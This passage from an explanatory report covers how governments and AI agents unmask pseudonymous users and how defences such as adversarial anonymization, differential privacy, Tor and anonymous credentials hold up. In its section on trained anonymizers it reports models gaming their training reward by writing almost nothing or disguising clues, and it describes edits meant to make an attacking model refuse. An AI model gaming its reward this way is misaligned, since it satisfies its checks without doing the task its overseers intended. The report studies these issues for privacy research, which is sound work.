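The government withdrew 12 of the 17 listed subpoenas, counting the two it replaced, but that share probably overstates how often resistance works. These subpoenas usually become public only when a company reports them, or when it tells the user and the user sues. If a company quietly complies, the case will probably never reach the list. T-Mobile disclosed its data on the day DHS issued the demand.

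Reddit disclosed data in response to 82% of the 1,179 law-enforcement requests it received worldwide in the first half of 2025, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*. Those requests covered all kinds of investigation. Of the 21 subpoenas Reddit received from DHS in the second half of the year, three sought the names of people who had criticised ICE, and Reddit described most of the others as routine.

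Whittaker (2026), in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government*, reports that DHS has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas since January 2025. Only a small share may concern critics, but the ACLU believes DHS has sent hundreds of this kind in the past year.

When DHS withdraws a subpoena, the judge never rules on whether the statute allowed it, so DHS can use the same statute to seek someone else's identity. In 2017 Twitter sued over a DHS demand for the name behind an account critical of immigration policy, and DHS withdrew the demand the next day. In the recent cases, companies have sometimes objected in private but have mostly left users to sue.

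### Grand jury subpoenas

In February 2026 DHS issued a customs summons for data on a Reddit user who had criticised ICE. The user's lawyer suspects that it was prompted by a post about the officer who shot Renee Good, a protester in Minneapolis, and about where the officer had lived. The user went to court, and DHS withdrew the summons on 27 March. Four days later, federal prosecutors in Washington used a grand jury subpoena to demand information about the same person, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* (2026) reports.

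A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime. Prosecutors issue subpoenas on its behalf, usually without a request from the jurors or approval from a judge. Ignoring one can lead to fines or jail. According to Just Security, prosecutors don't need probable cause, and anyone who challenges a subpoena must prove there is "no reasonable possibility" that the records are relevant to the investigation. This is very hard to prove when the investigation is secret. A former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that she had seen only one challenge in 37 years, and it failed.

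The Reddit user asked the court to cancel the subpoena and unseal the case. James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, ruled against both requests, according to the user's lawyers at the Civil Liberties Defense Center (CLDC). By late October the case was before an appeals court (Trujillo, 2026, *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users*).

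The other case in the table followed the same sequence. An X user made what their lawyer calls a sarcastic remark about donating to the officer who shot Good, and included an address already circulating online. The user challenged a DHS summons in Texas, DHS withdrew it, and prosecutors replaced it with a grand jury subpoena.

In November 2026 four more users filed a class action against what prosecutors call Investigation 18. ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) counts at least 35 subpoenas in it, including some to Bluesky, X and Meta. According to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026), one plaintiff had responded to a shooting by writing "Burn ICE to the ground", and another, a student, swore at DHS, ICE and President Trump. In Robinson's *Feds trying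 to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (2026), an ICE spokesperson said that the agency investigates "all credible threats" to its staff and their families, and denied that it was trying to suppress speech. The government must answer the lawsuit by 14 December, and Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects anonymous speech. Ruane notes that the Supreme Court has upheld the anonymity of pamphleteers, door-to-door missionaries and members of political groups who faced racist violence. But the amendment doesn't protect real threats, and prosecutors can argue that they need a name to determine whether a post was a threat. This is probably why the plaintiffs allege bad faith. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court required reporters to testify before grand juries but left room to challenge bad-faith investigations.

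Even grand jury subpoenas sometimes fail when a company objects. In the first half of 2026, Reddit contested four that concerned posts about ICE, and Whittaker reports that prosecutors withdrew them or stopped pursuing the data. By October, Google, Meta and other companies were also resisting broad demands from ICE, according to Hindustan Times' *Tech Giants Ramp Up Resistance to ICE* (2026).

### Demands for chat logs

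AI companies hold records of things people tell chatbots but would never post online. Like other companies, they may have to hand over whatever they still have.

In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. The administrator of a child-abuse site had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account that had entered them. This was the reverse of the usual request, because the agents had the text and wanted the account. But human investigators had already identified a suspect by profiling him from what he said about his life, including his years in Germany and his links to the US military.

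OpenAI also reports some users to the police on its own initiative. In August 2025 it said it sends conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who may alert the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because these conversations are private.

The company's threshold drew criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over conversations about violence. Staff had considered telling the police but decided the risk was not imminent enough. After the shooting, OpenAI said it would refer users to the police more readily.

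It is easy to see in retrospect that a report to the police might have saved lives, but a lower threshold also means reporting more people who were writing a crime novel or describing an intrusive thought they would never act on. To judge a threshold, outsiders would need to know how many referrals involved a real threat and how many threats the reviewers missed.

### Bought data

An agency that buys data from a broker doesn't have to notify anyone or defend a subpoena in court. Brokers can link a phone's location history to a name, so an agency can start with a place, such as the site of a protest, and find out who was there.

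DHS's inspector general found in 2023 that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had all broken privacy rules when they bought phone location data, and that one employee had used it to track colleagues. A report for the US Director of National Intelligence, which the government declassified the same year, acknowledged that intelligence agencies could often identify people in supposedly anonymous commercial data. These official admissions leave little doubt that agencies bought such data and could identify people with it, but neither report includes a case in which an agency used it to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account.

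Agencies also pay companies to watch social media. ICE asked contractors to monitor nine platforms in real time and log criticism of the agency daily, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), and then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. The request shows only what ICE wanted, not how many posts Amivero records or whether ICE tries to identify the people who wrote them. If it does, it could use the logs as a list of accounts to name in subpoenas.

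### AI that searches for people

InquiryIQ, a prototype from the face-recognition company Clearview AI, is the nearest official counterpart to the researchers' dossier agents. Clearview already lets police upload a photograph and search for matching faces among images collected from the internet. InquiryIQ starts from a possible match and searches the web for the person's addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts, according to a WIRED report cited by Lacsina in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

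Aliases make this relevant to pseudonymous accounts, because a photograph of someone at a demonstration could lead first to a name and then to an account that has never shown their face. But if the face match is wrong, everything the agent finds will be about somebody else. An accurate list of that person's jobs and relatives might make the false match more convincing.

Clearview says it has not released InquiryIQ to police and that people would have to verify the results. It also argues that software could keep a clearer record of how an investigator found each fact. Such a record would improve on an officer's memory of the search, provided that defendants could see it. Clearview has published no error rate, so InquiryIQ's accuracy can't be compared with that of the agents researchers have tested.

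Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police* quotes a WIRED report on a system from Flock, which makes cameras that read number plates. The system can search police case files, emergency call logs and commercial identity records. It can use a plate number to find a name, a home address and a list of relatives. Flock had told the public that its technology "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals".

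Evidence from outside the United States comes mainly from AI companies, which can see what their users ask. OpenAI reported the Chinese monitoring tool in February 2025, and that October it reported banning more accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. Another asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and a third asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia.

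The last two requests are clear attempts to unmask people with a language model. OpenAI said that its models returned only publicly available information, but this is only partly reassuring because the dossier agents also used mostly public information. Still, nothing in the report suggests that the users got the names they wanted. OpenAI also relied on its own judgment to attribute the accounts, and it can't see how governments use models that run on their own computers.

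None of the public court files, contracts or company reports described here documents a case in which a government used a language model to correctly identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. The Reddit case is weak evidence that ICE could not do so at the time. By April, its agents had tried and failed for more than a month to identify the user, according to The Intercept (2026). The agents may have had no suitable tool, or the user may have revealed too little. The agents may also have wanted account records because those would be better evidence in court than a model's guess.

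If an agency used an AI model to identify someone from their public posts, this would be much harder to detect than a subpoena. Platforms often notify users when an agency demands their data, but nobody notifies users when an agency feeds their public posts into a model. If the model produced a name, investigators could check it by ordinary means and never mention the model in court. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens.

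### The law on combining facts

The mosaic theory in American law fits this kind of inference. It comes from an earlier stage of *US v. Jones*, the GPS tracking case. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the tracking was a search under the Constitution because hardly anyone would have seen all of the suspect's trips, even though anyone could have seen each one, and together they revealed far more about his life. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the majority avoided the theory and ruled against the police because they had attached a device to the car.

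In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered 127 days of location records that the FBI had obtained from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant. Courts had generally held that people lose their constitutional protection for information they give to a company. The Court ruled five to four that this rule did not cover such a detailed record of someone's movements, and that the government needs a warrant to demand seven days or more of it. It called the decision narrow and left the old rule in place for ordinary business records, so a subpoena is still enough to get the name and email address behind an account.

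Four years of posts by saltmarsh_owl could reveal as much about Ines Falk as 127 days of location data. *Carpenter* helps her less than this comparison suggests, because the Court stressed that people hardly choose to share their phone's location, and she chose to publish every post. The mosaic theory is also hard to apply. If reading one post is not a search but reading 2,000 is, a court has to decide when reading becomes a search, and an officer has to know before reaching that point.

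*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had demanded from a company, and government lawyers have argued that it does not apply when an agency buys data that any other customer could buy. A federal statute restricts what phone companies and online platforms may give the government directly, but it largely does not cover brokers that get similar data from apps. An agency may therefore be able to buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand.

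The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed much of this gap by requiring a court order for such purchases, though it would not have stopped an agency from running a model on public posts. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and it lapsed. Members of both parties have since proposed similar rules. In May 2026 Republican senators announced a bill that would instead protect the anonymity of federal officers, by making it a crime to publish identifying information about them in order to interfere with their work.

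### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, the gap for purchased data was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But he said the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically combine these scattered facts into a picture of anyone's life on a huge scale. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the department could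 carry out.

Both sides could have been sincere, because they defined mass surveillance differently. If an agency buys location data on a million people and has a model write a profile of each, Amodei would call that mass surveillance, but it may be lawful under the government's reading of *Carpenter*. A promise to obey the law would not rule out what Anthropic was worried about. The department also had a reasonable point that elected lawmakers are better placed than a company to set limits on the armed forces, although Congress has had years to set this limit and has not done so.

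On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. After criticism that the wording was too loose, it announced an amendment that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers commercially acquired personal data. The amendment addresses Amodei's example more directly than a promise to act lawfully, but it still depends on what counts as deliberate, and it binds only that department, which does not include ICE. According to press reports, Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed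 to allow any lawful use.

### Threats to officers and chilled speech

Investigators have good reasons to want some of these powers. People use anonymous accounts to threaten others, stalk them and sell images of child abuse, and the victims can't go to court against someone they can't identify. A post that combines an officer's home address with a call for violence could get the officer or a family member killed. If police had to prove the threat was genuine before learning who made it, they would often be too late.

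This argument is stronger for specific threats than for posts that only swore at ICE or shared where its agents were working. According to Ruane, nine federal appeals courts have recognised a right to document police work in public. In many of these cases, a judge who saw the post before the government got the name could tell within a few minutes whether it was a specific threat.

The anonymous owner of one of the Los Angeles accounts told the court of being "haunted" by the thought of exposure and of picturing an armed raid at night, The Intercept reports. In New York, federal agents confronted a woman at the polling place where she worked and demanded that she sign a warning about threats to officers, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation. She believes they came because she had posted a newspaper's identification of the officer who shot Good. DHS says she also posted the officer's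 home address. She denies this, and DHS has not made the alleged post public.

These accounts show that fear of exposure is real, but people who sue are unusual, and they have to convince a court that they have suffered harm. It is harder to measure how many others say nothing. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation. This suggests that people avoided lawful, harmless reading. But the whole country heard the news at once, so it is difficult to rule out other causes.

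In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Stoycheff showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular, but mainly if they considered such monitoring justified. The participants only reported what they would do, and they had nothing to lose by speaking.

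Both studies predate language models that could investigate a pseudonymous account. They also looked at whether people read or spoke at all, so neither would have counted a change in the personal details people share. For example, a nurse who fears identification might keep criticising her hospital but stop mentioning her shifts, her brother and her dog.

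## Tests of defences that change what people publish

A nurse might try to stay anonymous by not mentioning her shifts or her dog in her posts. Hospitals, courts and companies similarly edit identifying details out of text before releasing it. But those details are often what makes a text worth reading.

### Why removing names is not enough

The usual way to anonymize text is to have a program replace names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items with a blank or a label. Wen and Li describe this as standard practice for large releases. The program recognises certain kinds of words, so it misses clues that depend on knowledge of the world.

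In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) test anonymized text by having a strong language model try to infer personal details from it. Traditional tests instead score an anonymization program by how many identifying phrases it finds. In one example, someone was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A program that deletes only the present age would get half marks for finding one of the two phrases, but the iPhone came out in 2007, so the reader can still work out that the person was born around 1998. In another example, a writer recalls walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

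Labels also show an attacker where something is missing. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a system that puts realistic false values into messages to AI assistants instead of labels. In a trial of 100 messages, a language model recovered 1.53% of the values hidden by labels and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes. The trial and the difference were both small, and replacing names doesn't remove contextual clues such as the mention of the left shark.

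Redaction can make someone easier to pick out. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the logs that companies share with engineers after an AI agent makes a mistake. They created 240 logs about invented customers and tested whether a program could match the request in each log to the right one of 32 customers. With the raw logs, it singled out the right customer in only 65, because other customers' details also appeared and those customers tied for first place. After pattern-based redaction, it succeeded in 225. The redaction had removed the competing names but missed some identifiers in other formats, such as encoded email addresses.

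Replacing every form of an identifier with a consistent pseudonym defeated the matching program. But an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 logs, whichever of 15 redaction methods Xu and colleagues used. Record counts don't look like personal data, so a standard list of identifiers would probably omit them.

An institution can look for such clues by having testers try to identify people in the data. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes a test of this kind on search records anonymized for the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires Google to share search data with competitors. The testers used AI models to gather names from sources such as conference programmes and professional directories, then looked for searches that fitted those people. Someone who travels to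 a conference may search for both the venue and things near home or work, a combination few other attendees will share.

The institution can also withhold the data. Lermen and colleagues note that this has generally been the only effective protection for supposedly anonymous tables, and they argue that text deserves similar caution. If Anthropic had kept its redacted interviews private, agents would not have identified any of the scientists. But a person who wants to take part in a forum can't withhold what they write.

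### Adversarial anonymization

Staab and colleagues developed a method called adversarial anonymization, in which one language model attacks a text and another edits it:

1. The attacker tries to infer attributes on a fixed list, such as the writer's age, job and location, and explains its reasoning.
2. The editor uses these inferences to remove the clues or make them vaguer.

The attacker then reads the new version, without seeing the old one. The loop ends when the attacker can't infer anything on the list, or after a set number of rounds.

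Suppose saltmarsh_owl wants to hide her job and location. Two rounds might go like this:

| Version | Text | What the attacker infers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Missed the ferry home after three nights on the children's ward, so I walked my three-legged greyhound round the harbour until the trams started. | A children's nurse, probably in Gothenburg |
| After round 1 | Missed my ride home after three nights at the hospital, so I walked my three-legged greyhound until the trams started. | A hospital worker in a city with trams |
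| After round 2 | Missed my ride home after three night shifts, so I walked my three-legged greyhound until I could get a lift. | Nothing definite about job or city |

The final version reads naturally and hides both attributes, but it would be useless in a complaint about the children's ward. It still mentions the dog, the fact most likely to identify Ines Falk, because pets were not on the list.

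Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 profiles of real Reddit users, with GPT-4 as the final attacker:

| Text | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After Microsoft's commercial redaction tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds with GPT-4 | 45.3% |
| After five rounds with GPT-4 | 41.6% |

Without the attacker's feedback, the editor protected people less after five rounds than the full method did after two. The full method was better at hiding cities than countries, which are less identifying. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer only 1.3% of the cities, compared with 24.6% after commercial redaction, but it could still infer 46.1% of the countries.

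Each round of editing removed some meaning. Fifty people compared edited versions of artificial comments with the originals. On a scale where 1 means fully preserved, they rated the meaning 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Commercial redaction scored 0.47. Even after three rounds, most raters considered 88% of the edited comments usable in an online conversation.

The remaining 41.6% overstates how much the edited text reveals, since an attacker who simply guesses a person's sex will be right about half the time. In one case the editor had removed every reference to the writer being a woman, but the post was about lipstick and the attacker still guessed correctly. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, measured the effect of guessing in a test with 16 invented companies. Always giving the most common answer was right for 479 of 1,842 questions, or 26%, and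 such guesses accounted for most of every model's score.

The method may also protect people less than the figures suggest. In the best results, GPT-4 was the attacker, the editor and the final judge, so a clue it tended to miss could survive every round and never count as a failure. Models in late 2026 are much stronger, and an attacker may know things about the target that aren't in the text.

### Later versions and their weaknesses

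Using GPT-4 cost under $0.035 per comment per round, so three rounds on 1,000 old comments would cost about $105 at most. Sending the private text to OpenAI is a bigger problem, so much of the later work tries to make the method run on the writer's own computer. *AgentStealth* (2025) trains a small model both to attack text and to anonymize it. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that small models running the original loop can destroy a text's meaning, because the loop has no good way to decide whether another edit is worthwhile.

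In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to remove private information from text. During training, the model writes several versions of a text, a fixed earlier copy of the model scores them for privacy and meaning, and the training favours the versions with better scores. The trained model runs entirely on the user's device at about 1% of the cost of using GPT-4o. It removed substantially more private information than the original loop did with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, and its overall balance between privacy and usefulness was similar or better.

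Some earlier attempts at training went wrong. Without a minimum length, the model learned to protect privacy by writing almost nothing. When the training penalised only correct guesses by the attacker, the model learned to disguise clues instead of removing them. For example, it might have changed "children's ward" to "a room full of tiny tyrants", leading a weak attacker to guess that the writer was a teacher. A stronger attacker could see through such disguises. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh solved this by penalising any confident guess, right or wrong.

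That result is a reason for caution about methods that try to mislead an attacker, such as IncogniText, which Wen and Li describe as steering inferences towards false attributes. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) instead describes a method that edits the words an attacking model relies on most, then adds small changes meant to make that model refuse to answer. A refusal could stop a casual user of one assistant, but a determined attacker can try another model.

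These defences don't help if the list of attributes to hide leaves out an unusual identifying detail, such as the greyhound. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) searches each text for such details and adds them to the list. It then rewrites only the passages that contain them, and tests the result against agents that can search the web. In these tests, most of the protection seemed to come from choosing what to hide, while the way of rewriting mainly kept the text useful.

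### Differential privacy

A rewritten text that hides its author from every attacker in a test may still fail against a new one. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attacker. A program provides this guarantee by adding randomness, so that different inputs could plausibly have produced the same output.

Suppose *M* is such a program, *x* and *x′* are two possible inputs, and *y* is any output. The program satisfies the guarantee if

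Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x′*) = *y*]

for every pair of inputs that it promises to make hard to tell apart. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the output can shift anyone's odds between *x* and *x′*. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing about which input was used, and larger values allow it to reveal more.

A simple program for text could go through a post word by word, sometimes keeping the word and otherwise replacing it with a random one from a vocabulary of 10,000. To satisfy the guarantee for each word, it can keep the original with a probability of at most exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 9,999). The table shows what this means for an attacker who initially thinks two words equally likely:

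| ε per word | How sure the attacker can become | Chance of keeping the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 50% |

At ε = 1 the protection is good, but a 20-word post would almost certainly keep none of its original words. At ε = 9.2 half the words stay the same, but the guarantee is nearly worthless. The ε values for the individual words add up, so at 9.2 per word the limit for the whole 20-word post is 184.

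Better programs favour replacements with similar meanings, which makes the text more readable. "Gothenburg" might become "Malmö" instead of "spoon". But the privacy guarantee is then strong only between similar words, so it may hide which city Ines Falk mentioned, but not that she mentioned a city.

A published value of ε means little unless the reader knows what it applies to. A guarantee for each word is much weaker than one for a whole post, and a guarantee for each post weakens as someone publishes more of them. None of these guarantees covers facts that an attacker can find elsewhere.

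Differential privacy works better for an institution with text from thousands of people. The institution can train a model while limiting the influence of any one person's writing, then publish new text that the model generates. This adds randomness to the training rather than to each sentence, so the generated text can be quite readable. A hospital could use this method to share typical complaints with researchers, but it wouldn't help a nurse who wanted people to read her own complaint.

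### Disguising writing style

Posts can reveal who wrote them through both facts and style, and a defence that changes one can leave the other intact. For example, a paraphrase of "I work nights with sick children" still describes a children's nurse. In Staab and colleagues' comparison, paraphrases by Dipper, a language model built for the task, gave only slightly more privacy than the original posts and were much less useful.

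Wang, Juola and Riddell repeated a well-known 2012 experiment in which people tried to hide their usual style or imitate another author, and in which software translated texts into another language and back. They got similar results, but concluded that the original study had overstated how well these defences worked because it had no control group. People who write about an unfamiliar subject may become harder to recognise even without disguising their style. However, they found new evidence that translating a text into another language and back makes standard attribution programs less accurate, which is encouraging because it takes no skill.

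Translation may work less well against a language model, which can also use the post's subject and opinions, and a good translation preserves both. Having a chatbot rewrite the post should change more of the writer's habits, but an attacker who suspects this can put the candidates' known writing through the same chatbot before comparing it. The writer also has to disguise every post, including quick replies late at night.

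### Planting false details

Paleka and colleagues tested false information as a defence for one volunteer in their profiling study. According to 爱范儿, they thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on social media, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared these details with other sources and noted in the dossier that its target was deliberately using light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect. Checking whether she existed added about 5% to the agent's budget, which would be $5 for a dossier at the average price of $100.

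This test involved only one person and a few small, reversible changes, and the true details were already online. False details might work better if someone planted them consistently from the day they opened an account. Al Ameen tested a more systematic approach on 16 invented people, using a program that chose decoys to mislead a particular method of inferring facts. The decoys halved that method's correct answers, but the effect did not carry over to a different method. A real person wouldn't know which method an attacker would use.

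Planting lies can also harm the person doing it. Friends and employers may believe the lies, and an agent that detects the deception may make its user more suspicious. Al Ameen therefore tested a defence that keeps statements true but makes them less specific, much as Ines might write "I work shifts" instead of "I work nights with children". In the test with invented companies, this prevented four language models from finding any fact that appeared in only one document, and it took 40% less editing than deleting the facts. A fact that appears in several places would need an edit in each.

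### Separate accounts and shorter histories

People can also use different accounts for different subjects, so that the accounts share less information. In the film experiment by Lermen and colleagues, recall rose steeply with the number of films that a person's two accounts had in common. This suggests that keeping subjects apart helps, but the people with more films in common also wrote more, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much it helps.

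Splitting posts between accounts helps most when an attacker has to search many people. Ko and colleagues found that two known ratings were often enough to identify someone in a pool of only 1,000 people from the Netflix data. Rare facts also make a person easier to identify than common ones do. If Ines Falk complained about work on one account and wrote about her greyhound on another, mentioning the dog's missing leg once on each could be enough to link them. The account with her complaints would also have less history, so other users may find it harder to trust.

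Deleting old posts reduces the material an attacker can combine, but a short history may still be revealing. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, emphasises that the method in the Facebook advert study could profile people over short periods. However, the results from a single session were modest and the guesses improved with more data, so deleting old posts should offer some protection.

Deletion works best before anyone has copied the posts. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used were already in several large public data collections, and deleting a comment from Reddit does not remove it from those collections. Deletion also does not change a language model that has already been trained on the post.

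Deleting posts can also reveal information. If Ines deleted every post about the ward on the day her manager asked who had written them, the timing might confirm the manager's suspicion. Al Ameen therefore allows deletion as a defence only when there is good reason to think nobody will learn anything from the missing posts.

### Knowing what to hide

All these methods require people to know which details could identify them, and many don't. Most of the volunteers who read their dossiers were surprised by some of what the agent had found. However, they were reacting to finished dossiers, so their surprise doesn't show how well they would have edited their posts if somebody had warned them.

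Staab and colleagues suggest showing writers what the attacking model infers, so that they can decide for themselves whether a text is safe enough. Ines might then remove the dog but keep the ward, which is the point of her complaint. Asking a commercial chatbot to do this would reveal the draft to another company.

Al Ameen's analyser avoids that by running on an ordinary laptop without a language model, and it cites the exact words behind each inference. In the test with invented companies, 93% of the checkable answers it certified were correct. Language models that quoted evidence for their answers were right 49% to 73% of the time. But the version for individuals covers only 39 of 97 questions about a person's life, so a clean result doesn't prove that a post is safe.

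Even a perfect tool couldn't change material that the user doesn't control. Antipov reports that some of the unexpected findings in the dossiers came from information that relatives and acquaintances had posted online. Ines can edit her own posts and ask her brother to remove the caption that calls her his sister, but he may refuse, or someone may already have saved the page.

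## Protections built into networks, platforms and AI services

Some protections are built into the services people use and do not depend on what they write. A network can hide where a post came from, a website can check a person's age without learning their name, and an AI company can answer a question without knowing who asked it. But each works only against certain attackers, and most do nothing against someone who tries to identify the person behind the pseudonymous account saltmarsh_owl by reading its posts.

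### Tor

When Ines Falk posts from home, the forum can record her IP address, and officials can ask her internet provider whose it is. Tor, a free anonymity network, breaks this link by sending her traffic through three relays, which are computers run by different people, mostly volunteers:

1. The guard relay sees Ines's IP address but not which site she is visiting.
2. The middle relay sees only the relays on either side of it.
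3. The exit relay connects to the forum but does not see Ines's address.

Her computer wraps the traffic in layers of encryption, and each relay can remove only one. The forum sees the exit relay's address instead of hers. In May 2026 Tor had about 10,000 relays and 3 million daily users (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *InstantCoFFEA*). A commercial VPN usually sends everything through a single company, which can see both the customer's address and the sites they visit.

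Tor's main weakness is that encryption hides what the data packets contain but not their timing and size. If a burst of packets leaves Ines's home and a burst with nearly the same rhythm reaches the forum a moment later, someone watching both ends can infer that she is visiting the forum, an attack known as traffic correlation.

Hong and colleagues simulated how often different observers could see both ends of a connection:

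| Observer | Connections seen at both ends |
|---|---|
| Someone running relays with 1% of Tor's bandwidth | 0.02% |
| Someone running relays with 2% of Tor's bandwidth | 0.09% |
| The best-placed network operator | 2.9% |
| The Amsterdam internet exchange, where many networks swap traffic | 12.9% |

An observer who sees both ends still has to work out which connections match. The researchers' program turns traffic patterns into embeddings and looks for the nearest ones, much as the account-matching systems do with profiles. With about 200,000 connections on each side, the matching took 39 seconds, compared with 573 seconds for an earlier method, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

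The larger obstacle is the number of wrong pairs. In one simulation, the observer with 1% of Tor's bandwidth saw 13,889 connections entering the network and 36,300 leaving it. These make 504 million possible pairs, of which 352 were correct. A program that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 504 false matches. The new program's combined score for precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 when every connection had a match and 0.53 under these more realistic conditions.

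This helps Ines less if the police already suspect her. They could watch only her home connection and the forum's, which leaves far fewer pairs to compare. They might not need a complete recording either. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a program designed to work with partial and noisy traffic.

Tor also does not alter what a user posts. Details such as the three-legged greyhound and the night shifts still reach the forum, and the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested did not need an IP address.

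### Anonymous credentials

Hiding an address is not much use if the forum asks for an identity card. An anonymous credential is a cryptographic proof of a fact, such as being over 18, that does not reveal who holds it. It works in three steps:

1. **Issue.** An organisation that sites trust, such as a bank or government office, checks Ines's age. It signs a digital credential, which she stores in a wallet app on her phone.
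2. **Prove.** When a site asks whether she is over 18, the wallet uses the credential to compute a proof of that fact alone.
3. **Check.** The site verifies the proof with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties such a credential needs. Selective disclosure lets Ines prove she is over 18 without revealing her name or birth date. Verifier unlinkability prevents sites from using the proofs to recognise her when she returns or visits another site. Issuer unlinkability prevents the bank from finding out where she uses the credential.

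An ordinary digital signature fails the last test, because the issuer can keep a copy and recognise it later. One solution is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. In an example with very small numbers, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3.

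- Ines's phone chooses the token 5 and hides it with a random number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7.
- The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28.
- The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
- A site checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the site saw 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they cannot connect the two pairs, because the random number could have been anything. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret.

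Ines can use this token only once, since a site would recognise it the second time. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by proving that the wallet holds a valid signature without revealing it. In the basic version that EFF describes, the wallet commits to some hidden data and then answers a series of challenges, which it can pass reliably only if its claim is true. If a cheat had an even chance of passing each challenge, the chance of passing 20 would be about one in a million. To save time online, the wallet uses a fixed calculation to derive the challenges from its own commitment and sends the whole proof in one message.

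### Age checks in Europe

Many age checks still require people to upload an identity card, which gives the site or its contractor their name, photograph and birth date. EFF points out that users cannot verify that a company has deleted this data, and that age-check companies have already had data breaches. If the forum kept Ines's card with her account, a thief could connect saltmarsh_owl to her legal name without having to infer anything. With a zero-knowledge proof, the forum would learn only that she was old enough.

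EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Liang (2026), in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, reports that Romania has launched one. The European Commission has designed a separate app for age checks. According to its technical site, ageverification.dev, the Commission made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method in the app's specification in August 2026, with a plain signed statement as a fallback. But EFF reported the same month that the proofs worked only in a demonstration version, not in the app people could use.

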